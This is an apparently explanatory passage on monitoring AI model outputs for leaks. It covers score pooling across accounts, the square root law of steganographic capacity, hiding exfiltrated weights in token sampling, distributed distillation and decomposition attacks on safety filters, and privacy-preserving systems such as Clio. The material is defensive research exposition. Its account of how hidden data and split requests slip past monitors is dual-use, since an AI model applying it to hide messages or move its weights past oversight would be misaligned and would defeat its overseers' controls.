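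| Hidden trait | Not measured | Not measured | A model that trains on the outputs | Differences too small to see in one list | Analysis of whole datasets |
| Company documents and plans | Varies | Varies by query | Anyone who logs the agent's searches | Facts that emerged only from several queries | Training against combined leaks, removing names |
| Training text | One passage to a whole book | For some passages, one copy in 1,000 samples | Anyone who samples repeatedly | Text absent from the first sample, copies with small changes | Private training |
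| Membership in the training data | 1 bit per document | About 0.001 bits per score in a weak attack | A tester with many documents | Nearly everything, since one score is little better than a coin toss | Private training |
| Final-layer weights | 131 million weights in LLaMA 7B | Four logits per answer | A customer with thousands of answers | Everything, since each answer was normal | Changing what every answer contains |
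| Capabilities | No clear size | No clear rate | A company training its own model | Ordinary requests and answers | Links between accounts, limits on access to reasoning |
| Full weights | 8 trillion bits for 1 TB | Up to 0.09 bits per token after checks | An accomplice outside | Data hidden in normal-looking text | Recomputing answers from the seed |

At these rates, an observer needs tens of lists to recover the PIN, while an intruder needs about 90 trillion tokens to send out the weights.

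Pooling outputs exposed the leak in three of the eight cases: hidden traits, distillation and stolen weights. In the other five cases, defenders mainly changed what the outputs contained or depended on.

### Averaging scores across an account

Suppose a monitor scores every output, for example on how unusual its wording is. The scores of honest outputs follow a normal distribution, and leaking outputs score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average. The provider accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the monitor flags an output when its score is more than 3.09 standard deviations above the average for honest outputs. It flags only 0.19% of leaking outputs, less than twice the rate for honest ones.

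Now suppose the monitor averages the scores of n outputs. As in the pooled membership tests, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations then equals 0.2√n standard errors. If every output in the group leaks,

chance of an alarm = 1 − Φ(3.09 − 0.2√n)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed number lies less than x standard deviations above its mean. With 1,000 outputs from one account, the shift is 6.3 standard errors and the monitor catches the account 99.9% of the time. The result is very different if the same 1,000 outputs come from 100 accounts:

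| What the monitor averages | Leaking outputs | All outputs | Shift in standard errors | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.19% |
| One of the 100 accounts | 10 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.7% |
| All 100 accounts and no others | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.3 | 99.9% |
| The 100 accounts and 900 honest ones | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2.0 | 14% |
| The 100 accounts and 9,900 honest ones | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.6 | 0.7% |

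A group of accounts can be too small to contain enough evidence of a leak, or so large that honest traffic obscures the evidence. In this example, testing the leaking accounts separately works no better than averaging them with 99 times as many honest accounts.

The monitor also has to combine the outputs' scores rather than count alarms, because counting alarms discards most of the information. About 1.9 of every 1,000 leaking outputs trigger an alarm, compared with 1.0 of every 1,000 honest ones. To keep its false positive rate below 0.1%, a monitor that counted alarms would have to wait for at least six before flagging an account, and it would then catch the leaking account only about 1.4% of the time.

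The calculation assumes that honest accounts differ only by chance. Real users have habits, and a poet's outputs may always score higher than an accountant's. If these habits make the long-run averages of honest accounts vary by 0.1 standard deviations, the shift of 0.2 is at most twice the normal variation between accounts, so detection can't exceed about 14% however many outputs the monitor collects. Comparing each account with its own past would remove the effect of stable habits, but it would not reveal an account that has leaked from the start.

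### The square root law

A sender who hides data on purpose can choose how much to hide. Suppose they control n outputs and alter m of them, and each alteration raises the score by d standard deviations. The total score rises by md, while its chance variation is √n, so the monitor observes a shift of md/√n standard errors. A sender who wants to keep that shift below some limit c must therefore keep

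m ≤ (c/d) √n

If each altered output carries b bits, the hidden message can contain at most (bc/d)√n bits.

With d = 0.2 and c = 1, the monitor raises an alarm 1.8% of the time, and the sender can alter at most 5√n outputs:

| Outputs sent | Outputs the sender can alter | Share altered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| 1 million | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| 100 million | 50,000 | 0.05% |

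Sending a hundred times as many outputs allows only ten times as much hidden data at the same risk of detection. The same limit applies when every output is changed by a smaller amount, if the shift in the score is proportional to the amount of data hidden.

This square root law comes from research on steganography. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker studied how a monitor should pool evidence from many files and how a sender should spread a message across them. He found that secure capacity grows only with the square root of the number of files, and that in many situations the sender should not use all of them. The same idea can apply within one file. *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity* (2008) tested three ways of hiding data in digital images against four detection methods, and the results closely matched the law.

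The law makes large secrets much harder to leak undetected than small ones. If each altered output carries ten bits, leaking 1 TB of weights within the limits above would take about 2.6 × 10²² outputs, or about 70 billion years at a billion outputs a day. A 128-bit key needs 13 altered outputs, and even if these were the only outputs sent, the shift would be just 0.7 standard errors.

A similar limit applies to the requests a distiller sends. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, considers a distiller who wants more answers in a useful subject, such as mathematics, than ordinary users would request. If ordinary users devote a share p of their requests to it, the number of extra requests that n requests can contain without becoming detectable is about

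√(2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α))

where α is the false positive rate. Khilar measured p as 1.48% in public chatbot logs. With α = 1%, a campaign of 1,640 requests a week for twelve weeks could include about 51 extra useful requests, on top of the roughly 290 that ordinary users would send anyway.

The square root law depends on how researchers model the sender, and *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking it "with a pinch of salt". Some models allow slightly more than √n, and in others the hidden message can grow in proportion to n. According to the paper, the difference seems to come from disagreement about which methods of hiding data are realistic.

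### When altered outputs match honest ones exactly

The derivation holds only if d is greater than zero. If altered outputs have exactly the same distribution as honest ones, the score does not shift, and checking more outputs does not help. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (2008) defines perfect security by this condition, under which no statistical test can reliably detect the hidden message.

An exact match is very hard to achieve in a photograph because nobody knows the precise distribution of natural images, but a language model computes the distribution of its next token explicitly. Suppose a model gives "a" and "the" a probability of 50% each. An uncompromised server chooses between them with a random number, while a compromised one could use a bit of an encrypted message instead. Encrypted bits look random, so each word still appears half the time.

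In this case, the leak's capacity grows in proportion to the number of outputs, and the monitor has to compare the words with those the seed would produce instead. Mismatches provide a new score, which the leak shifts by an amount the monitor can measure. The square root law then applies again, so capacity grows only with the square root of the number of outputs, unless the intruder can exactly imitate the pattern of honest errors.

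Khilar proves a related limit for groups of accounts. If some honest group behaves exactly like the distillers in a share π of weeks, a monitor with a false positive rate of α can detect at most α/π of the campaigns. For example, if such a group appears in one week in ten and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can detect at most 10% of campaigns. Companies that forward their own customers' requests may bring a monitor close to this limit. According to Khilar, Anthropic reported one operation that forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six requests per account per day.

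### Choosing which outputs to pool

Ideally, a monitor would pool the same outputs that the observer collects. For a PIN, those are the answers that depend on the same context. For a research agent, they are the searches for one company, and for stolen weights, they are the answers from compromised servers. But the defender often doesn't know which outputs the observer has.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* concludes that there is "no universally correct aggregation rule". An intruder could hide data in everything sent to one user, in the first token of answers to many users, or in all the outputs of one processor. The security team therefore has to decide whether to group outputs by user, request or hardware, and how long to accumulate evidence.

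A provider can test several groupings of outputs at once without losing much statistical power. If it tests five and wants to keep the total false positive rate at 0.1%, it can allow 0.02% for each, which raises the threshold from 3.09 to 3.54 standard errors. The monitor then needs about 670 leaking outputs instead of 560 to catch a leak 95% of the time.

Testing every possible group of accounts is impractical. There are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose 100 accounts from 10,000, and some of those groups will look suspicious by chance. The monitor needs other evidence, such as shared payment details or similar requests, to decide which groups to test.

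The provider also has to choose how to combine the scores within a group. Averaging works well when many outputs each provide a little evidence, but it can hide one very suspicious output. Suppose one output in 10,000 scores six standard deviations too high. The average moves by only 0.06 standard errors, so the chance of an alarm barely changes. A monitor that examined each output separately, with a threshold strict enough to keep the total false positive rate at 0.1%, would catch that output about 79% of the time. Checking outputs individually is therefore better for detecting a rare but obvious leak, such as a long passage copied from a book.

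### Ordinary users also form groups

Khilar tested group detection on a public collection of chatbot conversations, treating each IP address as an account. In each simulated campaign, 50 accounts together sent about 1,640 requests a week, and none sent unusually many. The monitor represents each request's topic numerically and compares each account with the previous month's traffic. It then searches for accounts whose topics have shifted in the same direction, and compares the most coherent group with those found in past weeks.

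Methods that tested each account separately detected at most 1% of the campaigns. In tests on 17 later weeks that Khilar had not used to design the monitor, three group methods detected 86% to 100% of campaigns based on a public set of mathematics questions. They raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks, twice the intended rate.

Almost all the accounts that one of these methods flagged belonged to the campaign, but the method found only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. Such a result can be enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't show the campaign's full extent. In another test, Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts, which a provider might identify from payment records, and searched for others with similar shifts. This recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign, but the test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and used thresholds set with knowledge of the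 test data.

Similarity among ordinary users limits detection. Students may ask about the same homework, and a company's staff may all use one template. A campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most unusual honest group that week. By Khilar's measure, coordination among ordinary users was about twice as strong in the later weeks as in the earlier ones, so a provider can't measure it once and rely on the result.

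The monitor detects a coordinated change of topic, which may have nothing to do with distillation. When honest accounts worked through a public set of test questions, as a company might do to evaluate a model, one method raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, roughly as often as it did for distillation.

The campaign accounts also made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in the main tests. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no method that both detected campaigns well and kept false alarms near the intended rate. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 campaign accounts would be only 0.05%. Attempts to avoid detection reduced the success of every method, in some cases to almost zero.

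### False alarms in a large service

Suppose ten accounts out of a million are leaking. A monitor that detects all ten, with a false positive rate of 0.1% per account, also flags about 1,000 accounts that are not leaking, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct.

Pooling an account's outputs allows the provider to set a stricter threshold. If the monitor flags only one honest account in ten million, it still catches a leaking account 87% of the time, because the leak shifts the average by 6.3 standard errors. In a typical week it would flag eight or nine of the ten leaking accounts and almost certainly no honest ones. Applied to single outputs, the same threshold would catch only about three in ten million leaking outputs.

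It is hard to know whether a threshold produces one false alarm in ten million, because real scores seldom follow a normal distribution that far from the average. In Khilar's tests, thresholds that were set once and never updated gave false alarms in 12% of later weeks, when the target was 1%. Updating them brought the rate closer to the target, but this requires past traffic that is free of leaks.

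A provider can instead choose cases for closer examination with a test that takes little compute. This first test can have a fairly high false positive rate, provided that a better test or a person checks its results before anyone loses access.

### Harmful questions split into harmless parts

Monitors that keep information from earlier requests, known as stateful defences, are also useful against people who seek dangerous knowledge. A model may refuse a dangerous question but draw on its knowledge to answer several harmless ones, whose answers the person can combine to solve the same problem.

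Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure the leak by how much the answers raise the questioner's confidence in the correct answer to the forbidden question:

leakage = p_after · log(p_after / p_before)

Here p_before and p_after are the probabilities the questioner assigns to the correct answer before and after the exchange. If that probability rises from 25% to 90% on a four-option question, the leakage is 0.9 × log₂(3.6), or about 1.7 bits. Unlike mutual information, this measure ignores what the questioner learns about permitted answers.

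In experiments with biology and chemistry questions, filters examined every request and reply. An attack usually involved six exchanges, and the filters flagged between 0.03 and 0.34 of them on average, depending on the subject and the model asking the questions.

Glukhov and colleagues then consider a service that limits the expected leakage of each answer to ε. Over k answers, the total is at most

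kε + a term for dependence between the answers

The extra term is needed because answers can reveal more together than separately, as the research agent's searches about Lee's Market did. If the answers are independent once the solution to the forbidden question is fixed, the term is zero and the limits can be added together.

One way to enforce the limit is to return a real answer only with probability t and an empty one otherwise, where

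t = ε / (the most that any single answer could leak)

Suppose one answer could leak up to two bits, and the service wants 100 answers to leak at most one bit in total. Each answer may then leak at most 0.01 bits, so the probability t of giving a real answer is 0.005, or one question in 200. Honest users who ask the same questions also get real answers at that rate. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any method with such a guarantee limits how useful the service can be, because the same knowledge can serve harmless and harmful purposes.

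Practical defences give up this guarantee and look for evidence of a harmful purpose across requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a safety classifier on parts of dangerous questions mixed with parts of related questions that models normally answer. The classifier judged one request at a time and had an AUC of 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Further training on examples of the attack raised the AUC to 0.76.

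The researchers then added a memory that kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests from a longer history. A language model read these requests together and decided whether the user was trying to do harm. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller, specially trained classifier, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on how well the judge can connect the requests. Attackers who adapted to the defence could still greatly increase its false positive rate.

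In November 2025, Anthropic described a group that used the company's coding assistant to target about thirty organizations, dividing the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic discovered the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. Aggregate monitoring requires a stable account for each user.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that makes such connections across accounts while the requests are arriving:

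1. A standard monitor scores each request for suspicion.
2. The system places the request in a group of similar ones from all accounts.
3. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated enough evidence, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together.
4. The language model decides whether to allow the request.

The researchers hid simulated attacks in harmless traffic. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and wrongly blocked something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor, which read each conversation separately, caught 75% with a false positive rate of 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% of attacks and the standard one 55%, both with a false positive rate of about 1.5%.

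Aggregate monitoring's advantage over inspecting single outputs shrinks as harmless traffic grows, but it persists. A false positive rate of 1.5% is far too high for a large provider to let the monitor block requests automatically.

The monitor also caught repeated attempts to get past safety training with variations of the same trick. Detection became more likely as related attempts accumulated across sessions. Within a single conversation, the chance of detection mostly stopped rising once the conversation was moderately long, so the extra information came from comparing sessions.

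### Readers outside the monitor's view

A provider sees requests and answers, but not what people do with the answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that requests and account records alone can't always show whether anyone is combining answers from separate accounts elsewhere. For example, three accounts with related questions could have identical records whether they belong to one person or to three strangers.

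Account monitoring can't detect an observer who sends the provider nothing, which happens in some of the eight cases. Someone who logs a research agent's searches never contacts the company that runs the agent. A membership test on a downloaded model runs on the tester's own computer, and a distiller can buy transcripts of other people's conversations.

The defender can measure what an observer could learn from the outputs taken together. One training method for research agents does this by estimating how much a whole series of searches reveals. This works even if the defender doesn't know whether anyone is listening, but it requires knowing which secret to protect and what the observer might already know.

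A provider can also create evidence by intervening. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspected group of accounts at randomly chosen times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. Because the times are random, ordinary changes in traffic can't explain work that consistently moves after a slowdown. In simulations, the method caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time. Running twelve weekly trials would also take nearly three months.

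### The privacy cost of monitoring

Monitoring across many outputs requires a provider to collect and compare information about its users, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The 2026 monitor for distributed attacks stores suspicious conversations from many accounts and shows groups of them to a language model. Khilar warns that pooling all users' requests can create new ways for information to leak.

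Some monitoring requires the provider to store very little. To calculate the average score in the earlier example, it can keep just the count and the total for each account and discard the text. It could also add random noise to each total, as in differential privacy. Noise large enough to hide any one output would hardly affect a total over 1,000 outputs. However, the provider can't tell from these numbers whether related questions are coming from different accounts. It has to keep more data to search more widely for such connections.

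Anthropic built Clio to find patterns across conversations with its Claude models while protecting individuals. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how it works. A language model first extracts features from each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and is instructed to leave out personal details. The system groups similar conversations and summarizes each group. It removes groups with few conversations (for example, fewer than 50) or few users. Finally, another model rates each summary from 1 to 5 on how well it protects privacy.

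These steps also determine which leaks Clio could help detect. It could reveal that many accounts are making the same kind of request, even if each makes only a few. It would miss a campaign below the minimum group size, since that limit protects small groups of attackers as well as small groups of honest users. It would also miss a slight change in how often lists start with an even number, because that detail would be lost when the model summarizes the request.

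The privacy protection isn't perfect either. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details could get through several stages, especially if the stages fail together. If four stages each missed 10% of such details, one in 10,000 would remain if the misses were independent, but 10% would remain if every stage missed the same ones. A summary could also reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any one person. In response, Anthropic audits the system regularly and updates it to use newer models as they become available. *CLIOPATRA* presents an attack designed to extract private information from this kind of summary, so the monitor's own output can become another source of leaks.

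Stored conversations can also be read by people the users never expected to see them. In the copyright case, OpenAI had to give the publishers 20 million conversations. A provider can reduce this risk by deleting text soon after scoring it, but investigators then can't recheck old conversations when they learn of a new kind of leak.

Recomputing answers from a seed checks the server instead of its users, but it also requires a log of every prompt and answer. Once the provider has checked a random sample, it can delete the text and keep only the number of mismatches with the recomputed answers for each server. Those counts are enough to detect a slow leak over months.
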